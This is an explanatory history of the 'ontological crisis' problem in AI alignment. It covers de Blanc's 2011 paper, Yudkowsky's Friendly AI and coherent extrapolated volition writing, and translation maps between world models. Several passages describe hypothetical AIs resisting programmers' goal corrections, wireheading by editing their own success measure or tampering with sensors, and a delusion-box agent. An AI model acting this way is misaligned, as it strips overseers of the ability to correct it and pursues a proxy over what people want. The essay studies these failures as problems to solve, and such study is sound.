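# History of the ontological crisis problem in alignment thought

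## How a goal depends on a picture of the world

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things that its new picture of the world does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named the problem, which belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. A programmer might give a machine a goal about the movement of atoms, and the machine might later adopt a quantum physics in which atoms are not basic objects. The goal and the world are the same as before, but the machine can no longer use the goal to decide which results are good. Writers on AI have repeatedly discussed this problem, or close relatives of it, under a series of names since 2001.

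A few institutions recur in that history. De Blanc wrote at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The institute soon turned to the dangers of such AI, was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now calls for a halt to AI development. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum about human rationality. In 2021 Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does mainly theoretical work on aligning machine learning systems with human interests.

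### Agents, models and utilities

De Blanc defines an agent as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose well, an agent needs a world model, an internal account of how its surroundings work. It uses this model to predict the results of actions, and prediction is the part that matters for questions about goals. Machine learning researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls it surprisingly ambiguous, since people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment will change.

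A result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that the problem also affects agents that have only a trained policy, a rule for acting, rather than a model that an engineer wrote by hand. The result covers agents that pursue many different goals, such as steering their surroundings into a chosen state, and never fall too far short of the best possible performance. A mathematician can use such an agent's choices to estimate how likely its environment is to move from one state to another. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the agent masters goals of greater depth n, which need longer planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The original theorem shows that a capable agent's behavior encodes how states follow one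 another, but the mathematician supplies the list of states, so it remains open which states the agent itself would distinguish.

An agent's ontology is the list of things and states that its world model can represent. A state is one way the world could be, described as fully as the model allows. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because two models can have the same list of states and assign them different probabilities.

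Much of an ontology consists of latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) points out that most things in ordinary life are latent. For example, light reaches the eye, and the brain infers a tree. The positions of the tree's atoms are also latent, and even a perfect reasoner could not work them all out from a video.

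A utility function, written U: O → ℝ, assigns each state in an ontology O a real number representing how good that state is. The function depends on the ontology because it is defined only for states in O. A state outside O has no utility value, rather than a low value or zero.

Since an agent seldom knows which state its action will bring about, it weighs the numbers by their probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is

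EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s),

the sum, over all states s, of the probability of s given the action times the utility of s. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three numbers to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4, and the advice reverses. An agent that meets a new kind of state therefore needs more than a place for it in the ranking. It needs an amount. (The encyclopedia attaches utilities to outcomes, and keeps the word "state" for things outside the decision-maker's control. De Blanc attaches utilities to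 states of the world directly, which is simpler for the present problem.)

### Learning a fact and changing the list

Most learning does not change the ontology. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, describes a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She thinks it 90 percent likely that the moth will eat the plant, and she has also considered that there may be a drought. If she then hears that a drought is coming, she has already considered every possibility involved, so she replaces her old probabilities with the ones she already held conditional on drought.

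Later she sees a moth land on a native plant and realizes that the moth could itself become a pest. She has no earlier probability for this, because she had never divided the possibilities that way. She has to change her list of possibilities before she can assign any odds.

An agent's picture of what is possible can change in different ways. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a home has considered only whether the rent will rise. Realizing that interest rates may also rise splits each old possibility into finer ones, which Steele and Stefánsson call refinement. Realizing that the landlord may sell the apartment adds a possibility that fits none of the old ones, which they call expansion. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), refinement draws finer distinctions within the same space Ω, while expansion replaces Ω with a larger space, Ω ∪ Ω′. Economists have proposed rules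 for how an agent should revise its beliefs in these cases. Under the best known, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's reverse Bayesianism (2013), the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about, but Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples to this rule.

This work on beliefs does not solve the problem about goals. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given and ask only how it should reason toward them. They also set aside cases in which the agent deletes old possibilities as well as adding new ones, and these cases cause the most trouble for a goal. A machine that gives up classical atoms, for example, loses the things its utility function was defined over.

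A designer could try to list every ontology in advance, and De Blanc expects practical designs to look something like that. The agent would start with a probability for each of many ontologies, so a discovery in physics would be ordinary learning, a shift of probability from one listed ontology to another. The utility function would still have to be translated from one ontology to all the rest, but a procedure would do this before anyone turned the machine on. A simpler approach to limited awareness, which Steele and Stefánsson consider and reject, is to add a catch-all state meaning "none of the above". Whatever its merits for beliefs, it does little for goals, because an agent can put a probability on "something I cannot describe" but has no basis for saying how good that something would be.

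### Fish and whales

An invented example shows why translating a goal into a new ontology is hard even when everything in the old one still exists. A machine tends a bay, and its old ontology has two states for what is swimming there, O₀ = {fish, no fish}. Its utility function is U(fish) = 1 and U(no fish) = 0. In this ontology, anything with fins and a tail counts as a fish, including whales. After studying anatomy and ancestry, the machine adopts a better ontology with three states, O₁ = {fish, whale, neither}.

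To go on using its goal, the machine needs a translation map φ, a function from states of one ontology to states, or probabilities of states, of another. De Blanc's maps run from the new ontology back to the old one. The machine gives each new state s the utility of the old state it maps to, so the new utility of s is U(φ(s)). Two natural maps treat whales differently. One goes by appearance and maps whales to "fish" because they have the shape that the old model used to identify fish, while the other goes by descent and maps them to "no fish" because they are mammals.

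| New state | Old state, by appearance | Utility | Old state, by descent | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fish | fish | 1 | fish | 1 |
| whale | fish | 1 | no fish | 0 |
| neither | no fish | 0 | no fish | 0 |

The old model distinguished only between a bay with fish and a bay without, and both maps give a bay full of cod a utility of 1 and an empty bay a utility of 0. The maps differ on whales, and this changes what the machine does. Suppose it can open a northern channel, with a 0.5 chance of bringing in fish and a 0.5 chance of bringing in nothing, or a southern one, with a 0.2 chance of fish, 0.6 of whales and 0.2 of nothing. The northern channel has an expected utility of 0.5 on either map. The southern channel has an expected utility of 0.8 if whales are counted as fish because of their appearance, and 0.2 if animals are classified by descent. A compromise map that gives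 a bay of whales a utility of 0.5 makes the two channels equal, but it also depends on a choice about what whales are worth.

One argument for the appearance map is that it preserves the machine's earlier verdicts. Last year the machine would have filed a whale under "fish" and valued it at 1, and under this map the whale keeps that value. But the map also preserves any mistakes in those verdicts. Perhaps "fish" was meant to pick out the kind of animal that cod and herring are. In that case, counting a whale as a fish was an error, just as counting a drifting plank would be, and the machine ought to correct it. The old ontology had a single entry for cod and whales, so it holds no information about which reading is right. Learning more marine biology would not help either, because facts about how whales breathe and what they descend from give the machine no grounds for choosing between the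 columns of the table.

The same problem arises in real cases. LessWrong's *ontology identification* page describes an agent that has a goal about carbon and then discovers neutrons. The agent must decide whether carbon-14 counts, given that it forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The page compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental parts of a person. On this view, anyone who moves a goal into a new ontology is also deciding a question of value, whether or not they notice. The page allows that part of the job, carrying over the clear cases and flagging the doubtful ones, may be purely formal. In the bay example, that would settle the first and last rows of the table, but someone would still have to judge the whale.

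### Whose goal, and whose model

De Blanc posed the problem of how an agent can carry its goal from its old model of the world into its new one, as the machine in the bay was doing. The agent has both models and can compare them state by state. Once it has translated the goal, it can discard the old model.

A mismatch can also exist between two minds from the start, without any change in the AI's ontology. For example, the people of a fishing village might count whales as fish and give their goal for the bay to an AI that has distinguished the two since its training. *The Pointers Problem* poses the difficulty in this form. It argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. To help them, an AI must find out what, if anything, corresponds to those variables in its model or in the world.

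This version is harder in some respects. The AI cannot inspect the villagers' model and has to infer it from what they say and do. It also cannot adopt that model, because a plan based on the villagers' understanding of biology would rest on bad predictions. But if it plans with its own model, that model may have no definition of "fish" in the villagers' sense. So the AI has to keep using both models for as long as it serves the village.

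The second version is easier in another respect, because the villagers can still be asked about whales, and they may even learn some biology and change their minds. Their answers help less when the AI draws distinctions they have never thought about or could not follow, and a very capable AI would presumably draw many of those. Their presence also changes what counts as success. For the machine with its own goal, the only standard for a correct translation is the goal it started with. But the AI in the village could produce a translation that matches the villagers' old usage perfectly and is still wrong, because they would reject it once they understood what a whale is.

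## Goals that refer to something outside the AI: Friendly AI writing, 2001–2010

An AI can notice that it has translated a goal wrongly only if it distinguishes the goal from its current description of that goal. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used this distinction in a design for "Friendly AI", his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In the design, which he called external reference semantics, the AI treats its stated goals as hypotheses about something outside its own mind, and what its programmers tell it as evidence.

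Yudkowsky's main concern was how to correct an AI after switching it on. He had raised the question on a mailing list by September 2000, in a passage quoted in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Fabulich, 2000). He imagined programmers who give an early AI a simplified goal because it cannot yet understand everything the full goal refers to. When they later try to replace the goal, the AI will tend to resist, since changing a goal gets in the way of achieving it. Fabulich replied that the programmers could shut the machine down and start again, or could give it, from the outset, the goal of doing what they ask even if they change their minds.

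A story in *Creating Friendly AI* shows why Yudkowsky distrusted goals of that second sort. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If the goal is fixed, the AI refuses any revision, because a revised AI would make fewer copies. If the AI has a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals, it gives up the copies and plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. An AI that aims to do whatever people ask could similarly change what they ask for. In the version with external reference and some other safeguards, the AI still thinks that copying is probably right, but it asks first because a ten-second delay would do little harm compared with destroying the Midwest by mistake.

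### Three ways to describe an aim

An AI that can think about its own goals has to represent them. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI keeps its idea of Friendliness in a concept labeled G0025, whose content is roughly "fulfill requests, don't violate volitions".

If the AI describes its aim as achieving whatever concept G0025 contains, it can succeed by editing the concept. For example, if a machine tending a bay aimed at "whatever my concept of fish contains", it could replace the content with "water" and be finished. This is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its measure of success instead of succeeding.

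The AI might instead aim at the description itself. This removes the motive to tamper, because an AI whose goal is to have requests fulfilled would not serve that goal by replacing it. But the same reasoning makes the AI resist programmers who try to change its goals. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two, and if it stops them, its future self will pursue all three. The AI judges both futures by its present goals, so it stops them. For the same reason, the machine in the bay would keep counting whales as fish even if its programmers tried to correct it.

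Yudkowsky recommends that the AI aim at a referent outside itself, which its description of the goal only approximates. The AI then distinguishes Friendliness from its evidence about Friendliness and from its current best description of it. The AI achieves nothing by editing that description, just as changing the color in one's concept of the sky does not change the sky. But it has a reason to accept the programmers' corrections to the description.

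Yudkowsky argues that an AI can aim at something outside its own mind because concepts are about outside things by default. He is answering the objection that whenever an AI looks up what a concept refers to, it finds only another concept. A mind that uses its concept of the sky is already thinking about the sky, and it needs a second concept only to think about the first. So the AI needs no special access to Friendliness, as long as it handles "Friendliness" by the rules it already uses for "sky".

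This seems right but incomplete, because the two cases differ in how an AI could discover its errors. An AI that wrongly believes a stove is cool will correct that belief when its predictions fail. A false belief about Friendliness may not lead to any failed predictions, except about what people will say.

### Goals as hypotheses

Suppose that a possible future has a 90 percent chance of meeting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that the description has a 90 percent chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies the two and gets an 81 percent chance that the future is really Friendly. (Strictly, 81 percent is the chance that the future fits the description and the description is correct, assuming the two are independent. A future might also turn out to be Friendly when the description was wrong, so the true figure could be higher.)

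Doubt about the description usually does not change what the AI does, because it applies equally to most of the options. It matters when an option would cut the AI off from further evidence. An AI that can still hear from its programmers may learn about the missing 10 percent and act on it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Friendliness may turn out to be X or Y, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50 percent chance if it does not. Asking is better whichever answer is true, so the AI has a reason to ask before it knows the answer, even without a separate goal of obedience.

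To treat a statement as evidence, the AI needs a model of where the statement came from. It has to believe that the programmers know something about Friendliness and that this knowledge causes them to type what they type. An engineer could instead attach a weight to each goal, call the weights probabilities, and let certain events raise or lower them. Yudkowsky points out that this is equivalent to a system with several goals of different strengths, and that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one". Such an AI would probably end up pursuing whichever events adjust the weights.

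Yudkowsky illustrates such a model with 100,000 possible worlds. The AI is considering an action or outcome X and at first thinks X is 90 percent likely to be Friendly.

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

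If the programmer types "X is Friendly", the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90 percent to 99.86 percent, because X is Friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds where the programmer types this. If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.90 percent (9,000 out of 9,009). If the programmer types nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises to 95.24 percent, because programmers in this model are more likely to comment when X is unFriendly.

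The first result depends heavily on the figure of 100, which means that the programmers approve an unFriendly X only once in a hundred times. Suppose instead that they have never thought about X and cannot follow it, so that they would approve it 80 percent of the time whether it was Friendly or not. The 100 then becomes 8,000, and after their approval the probability that X is Friendly is 72,000 out of 80,000, or 90 percent, the same as before. The programmers' approval is evidence only if it depends on whether X is Friendly. That dependence is likely to be weakest when the AI asks about distinctions that exist in its ontology but not in theirs.

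### The philosophical crisis

A young AI believes that its programmers are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky accepts this circular reasoning because a circular claim can still be true, but he thinks it limits how far the AI can trust its programmers. A mature AI might conclude from reading about human nature that there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything. Nothing they say could then raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8 percent, since untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy. An honest mistake does limited damage, but a deliberate lie is worse because people who lied about the goal might also have lied about the methods for catching lies.

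Yudkowsky describes a "philosophical crisis" in which an AI loses a chunk of its core philosophy. Catching its programmers in a lie could cause one. More generally, a crisis may occur when the AI faces a moral dilemma unlike anything its programmers prepared it for, or when it finds a human error basic enough to invalidate nearly all it was taught. In either case the AI is reasoning well, and a sensible person who checked its reasoning would find no mistake.

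Yudkowsky hoped greater intelligence would help an AI through such a crisis. He also proposed exercises in which the AI works out how an earlier or more limited version of itself would have coped. In his third idea, causal validity semantics, the AI treats its goals and code as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, so it can check whether they succeeded.

The philosophical crisis is a different problem from the ontological crisis, though it looks like an ancestor of it. If an AI built to keep a room warm discovers that its programmers lied to it about why, it still knows what a warm room is and doubts only whether keeping the room warm is the right goal. De Blanc's agent, given the same job, would have no reason to doubt its programmers, but after its model of physics changed it would no longer know which states count as warm. One discovery could cause both problems. De Blanc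 may well have known Yudkowsky's book, since he wrote at the institute that had published it, but his only reference is to a paper on a different subject by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

External reference semantics would solve about half of de Blanc's problem. An AI of Yudkowsky's design would regard "atoms" as part of its current description of the goal, so it would be willing to give up the word. But it would still need a new description, and the design includes no method for working out, in the language of quantum physics, what people who think in terms of warm rooms were referring to.

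### Whether there is anything to refer to

The design assumes that Friendliness is something definite and that the programmers know about it. Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to ask where the programmers' knowledge came from, and he conceded that external reference semantics does not answer that question.

He illustrates the assumption's effect with a traffic AI whose goal is "Travelness". Without stating a general rule, the programmers tell the AI that it is "Travelly" to get vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then vehicle 4,384, and so on, one at a time. Then the AI encounters vehicle 4,145, which they haven't mentioned. If Travelness exists apart from the programmers' words, the AI can expect it to be fairly regular and guess 40, but if Travelness is only what they say, from the moment they say it, the AI has no basis for choosing a speed.

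Even a faint expectation can affect what the AI does. A 10 percent chance that Travelness stays the same over time, combined with a 10 percent chance that the programmers will say "40", gives a 1 percent chance that 40 is right, which is enough for the AI to move the vehicle if nothing weighs against it. The AI might also overrule a weak instruction. If the programmers said "39" with a stated confidence of 0.001 percent, it would still think 40 more likely. An AI that believes in an outside referent can therefore fill gaps in its instructions, correct slips, and disagree with its programmers. That last ability is worrying if no such referent exists.

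Yudkowsky's provisional answer was that the programmers' knowledge comes from causes in human thinking, which he called shapers. One shaper is the expectation that anyone who deserves special treatment must be different in some relevant way. When a person makes a judgment they cannot fully explain, the AI stores an "anchor", a reference to what was going on in the person's mind at the time. A sufficiently advanced AI could in theory learn this from a brain scan, so he regarded an anchor as pointing to a physical fact. He hoped AIs that traced human judgments back to shared causes would reach nearly the same philosophy, whoever programmed them.

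This makes the premise easier to believe, since human brains exist. But facts about brains may not be enough to determine what the goal covers. Half of the fishing village might call a whale a fish and half might not, and a brain scan might show that nobody had ever formed a view on whether whales should count toward the goal. An AI with external reference semantics would probably treat the disagreement as noise in its evidence about a hidden fact and keep looking for that fact. If there is no such fact, the villagers need to decide, and the AI cannot find the answer by gathering more evidence about their present opinions.

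The AI accepts correction because it is uncertain, so it will become less willing to accept it as it grows more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

### Keeping a goal constant in a changing mind

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, came closer to the later problem. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) considers an AI that rewrites itself with Friendliness as its chief goal. If one revision makes the AI slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will plan the next revision with that poorer judgment, and the errors may build up. The AI could be given a second goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness unchanged, but Goertzel thought this would be extremely hard to carry out, because a mind defines each concept through its relations to all the others. The part of the system labeled "Friendliness" could stay the same while its meaning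 changed, because everything connected to it had changed.

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which recognizes that its goal needs translating, Goertzel's AI might never detect a problem. Goertzel suggested keeping the AI in constant contact with friendly people, because human minds that interact often tend to keep the same definitions, but he did not think this was certain to work.

Two months later, in another exchange with Goertzel, *Re: supergoal stability* (Yudkowsky, 2002) objected to treating a self-improving AI as a complex system that drifts. Yudkowsky argued that a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself makes choices, and that people who see only drift ignore the forces that make it more than a drifting system. This is a fair reply to the idea of random drift, but it does less to answer Goertzel's point about meaning, because an AI that carefully pursues Friendliness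 still relies on its current concept of Friendliness. External reference helps if the AI can check that concept against what people tell it, but its concepts of "people" and "telling" may be changing as well.

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which he presented as an update to part of his Friendly AI theory. He wanted a self-modifying AI to maintain an "abstract invariant", something about its goal that stays the same through every revision. He considered this fairly straightforward in theory and thought the hard part was choosing an invariant that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. His example was an AI trained to make humans smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces without its goal ever changing.

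He said that his earlier self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close". He added that he had known the mathematics but not the standard names, and had made up silly ones. Even so, he could see the foundations of the new proposal in the old work, and he had kept its central aim, a utility function that people can correct and that stays correctable as the AI changes itself. The evidence that the 2004 essay drew on the earlier theory is therefore its author's own account.

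Coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI has to predict the result of a similar but much longer extrapolation for everybody. Yudkowsky wanted that result to be a question of simple fact, which would give the AI's goal the definite referent that the 2001 design had assumed.

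One of the examples describes an ontological crisis without using the term. Fred, who comes from an imaginary group of hunter-gatherers, hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. No such beings exist. Yudkowsky predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will deepen even after Fred learns this, and he counts that wish as part of Fred's volition. Someone else translating the same hope might drop it altogether or look for the nearest available thing made of energy. Yudkowsky settles the matter by predicting how Fred would change as he came to understand the new ontology, rather than by comparing the two ontologies. This approach is attractive, but it requires Fred to have a stable reaction and the AI to be able to predict it.

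Yudkowsky accepted that the extrapolation might fail, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. He used "spread" for cases in which an extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable and "muddle" for cases in which it contradicts itself. If there is too much of either, the AI should call a programmer or shut down, and must not guess. *Creating Friendly AI* had also treated full agreement as an ideal, not a certainty, but the later essay specifies what the AI should do if no answer exists.

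*So You Want to Save the World*, a later discussion of open problems, still asks whether Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition are coherent ideas at all, given how confused human values are. One reply appears in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, an online reference work. On this theory, "right" refers to the result of applying a logical function to possible states of the world, and the function comes from extrapolating how people now make decisions. The referent then resembles the answer to a sum that nobody has worked out yet, and does not have to be an object in the universe. But the function takes states of the world as input, so somebody still has to choose the ontology for describing them.

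### Before the name

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote essays, now on LessWrong, that bear on changes in ontology. Those on reductionism argue that an airplane's wing does not exist in addition to its atoms. People describe the airplane at several levels, but the world has only one. A person who learns about atoms therefore need not stop caring about wings, though working out which arrangements of atoms are wings is a separate problem.

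In the essays on categories, a factory worker sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. When an odd object arrives, asking whether it is really a blegg is usually a way of asking something else, such as whether it contains the metal the factory wants. The whale in the bay is a similar case. Stuart Armstrong later borrowed bleggs and rubes for his own work on values. The essays resemble De Blanc's paper, but he does not cite them.

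The documented link is Roko Mijic, a LessWrong contributor. In the acknowledgements, de Blanc thanks Mijic and states that the two discussed the paper's ideas in 2009, but does not specify what Mijic contributed.

De Blanc may well have coined "ontological crisis" in this sense, but people in LessWrong comment threads from around 2010 were already calling it "the ontology problem". One list of the breakthroughs that coherent extrapolated volition would need included a solution to it. The wording was not yet settled, and *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, a LessWrong essay, uses "the ontological problem" for a different worry, that physics and the general scientific picture of the world are incomplete and leave consciousness unexplained. That worry is about whether an ontology is good enough, so it could arise even for an agent that never changed its ontology.

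In these threads, Mijic considered someone whose values depend on an ontology that is logically inconsistent in a way too subtle for that person to see. For example, a religious believer who has planned his whole life around God's will might lose most of what he values by learning the truth. Mijic asked whether it would be rational to find out, and whether the designers of a Friendly AI should guard against such a discovery.

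Another participant proposed avoiding the problem by leaving the outside world out of the definition of preference. On this proposal, a preference specifies what an agent should do in each possible state of knowledge, so no discovery about the world can make the preference undefined. External reference semantics, by contrast, ties the goal to something outside the mind. A third participant pointed out a drawback of the proposal, which is that people with a crude ontology would have to judge what an agent with a much better one ought to do.

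## The ontological crisis: Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper

Two years after his discussions with Mijic, de Blanc published a short paper in which he named the problem, argued that it matters, and proposed a tentative solution. In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits him as the first to define the problem.

### The argument

De Blanc starts from the premise that people build machines because they want something done. The goal they give a machine should therefore be something they want accomplished, and he assumes that this goal is a utility function over the states in the machine's ontology. A programmer who writes this function by hand has to understand what the states are. This is easy if the programmer designed the ontology, but a machine that learns its ontology from experience may end up with one that no programmer can understand.

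De Blanc argues that an agent permanently kept in an ontology its programmers understand would not be very powerful. He therefore considers an agent that starts with such an ontology, is given a goal defined in it, and later upgrades or replaces the ontology. The agent must then translate its utility function into the new ontology before it can make plans.

In de Blanc's example, a machine replaces its classical model of atoms with a quantum one. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from how atoms move. Physicists also define temperature for quantum systems, but the machine's utility function contains only the classical formula, so a person or procedure has to supply the new one.

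The premise most open to doubt is that the agent gives up its old ontology. One commenter in a later discussion argued that an agent whose beliefs and goal share a single ontology from the start can never abandon it. Such an agent would either grow increasingly confused or build a model of the new physics out of the old materials, and its utility function would still apply unchanged. But the function might no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended. For example, the machine might come to think of quantum physics as a program running on a computer made of classical atoms. Its temperature goal would still be well-defined, but it would now be about the atoms in the imaginary computer. The objection is probably right about some designs, but avoiding the crisis this way would not make them more useful.

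### Goals about sensations

The list of signals that an agent's sensors can produce is a part of its ontology that survives any discovery in physics. A camera has the same set of possible images whether the world consists of atoms or of quantum fields. A utility function that covers only sequences of sensory signals therefore remains defined under any change of ontology.

De Blanc's example of this approach is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Soares (2015) describes how it works in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Every observation AIXI receives includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its observations so far and gives more weight to those that a short program could produce. It then calculates the expected reward for every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and takes the first action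 of the best sequence. No real computer could do this calculation, but it is a useful standard for thinking about agents.

De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also wirehead. A machine rewarded when a thermometer reads 20 degrees could hold a flame under the thermometer and leave the room cold. Soares similarly distinguishes achieving goals in the world from maximizing sensory rewards, and thinks AIXI answers only the second problem.

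Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarizes a semi-formal argument, made by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau the same year, that such agents would deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive, and so get the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, the agent does better with the box once P is above about 0.83, and it can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

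Replacing the reward with a utility function over everything the agent has seen and done does not help much. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a later forum post, objects to a proposal of this kind because the function still depends on what the agent can see, not on what happens outside it. Goals about sensations therefore avoid the ontological crisis only by giving up what the builders wanted, an agent that cares about the room.

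### How to build a translation map

De Blanc works out his method for finite state models. A model of this kind has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. If a model has n states, the agent can write down everything it believes about the world in two sorts of matrix:

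- For each action x, an n × n transition matrix Tˣ. Each column stands for a current state and lists the probabilities of the possible next states.
- One output matrix A. Each column again stands for a state and lists the probabilities of the signals the agent might receive there.

The old ontology O₀ and the new ontology O₁ may have different numbers of states, but de Blanc assumes that the actions and signals are the same in both. The agent can therefore compare the two models by the signals they predict will follow its actions.

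The translation map φ runs from new states to old ones, as it did in the bay, but here it is stochastic, which means that it can send a new state to several old states with different probabilities. As a matrix, φ has one row for each old state and one column for each new state. The utility of a new state s is then the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

the sum, over all old states o, of the probability that φ sends s to o times the utility of o.

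Many maps are possible, and de Blanc sets out three requirements for a good one. First, φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, since the names of the states carry no information. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. Third, if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a perfect matching. He expects this last requirement to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality and so resemble each other. That expectation is reasonable for a theory of physics and its successor, but less convincing if the agent's first model was poor.

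De Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones, to measure how close a map comes to a perfect matching. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. The two maps let the agent use either model to imitate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new ontology, the agent translates its current state into the old ontology with φ, applies the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to the new transition matrix T₁ˣ. The old model should also predict the right signals after translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction.

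He scores closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)).

If p is certain of one result, the divergence is −log of the probability that q gave to that result. It is zero if q was also certain, and infinite if q had ruled the result out. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

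Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula as printed has an extra map in each of the two output terms, and the matrices then have the wrong sizes to multiply. De Blanc's prose describes the intended comparison.)

The utility function does not appear in this sum, so two agents with the same pair of models and opposite goals would translate their goals with the same map. This prevents an agent from biasing the translation toward a goal that is easier to achieve. But it also means that a difference between states affects the map only if it affects predictions. Suppose that the machine in the bay with the whales has sensors that report only shapes. The old model then predicts the right signal for a whale only if φ maps whales to "fish", so the output terms favor classifying by appearance, whatever the goal was meant to protect.

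### The corridor

De Blanc tried his method on an agent in a corridor. At first the agent believes the corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four cells are (0, 0, 0, 1).

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stand one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected, but any other answer would seem wrong to him.

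His program started with random maps and improved them by hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that lower the sum. The best result from ten runs was this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
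| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map matches each new end cell to the old cell at the same end, and each new cell beside an end to the old cell beside that end. The new middle cell is about equally likely to match either of the old inner cells. With this map, the goal (0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

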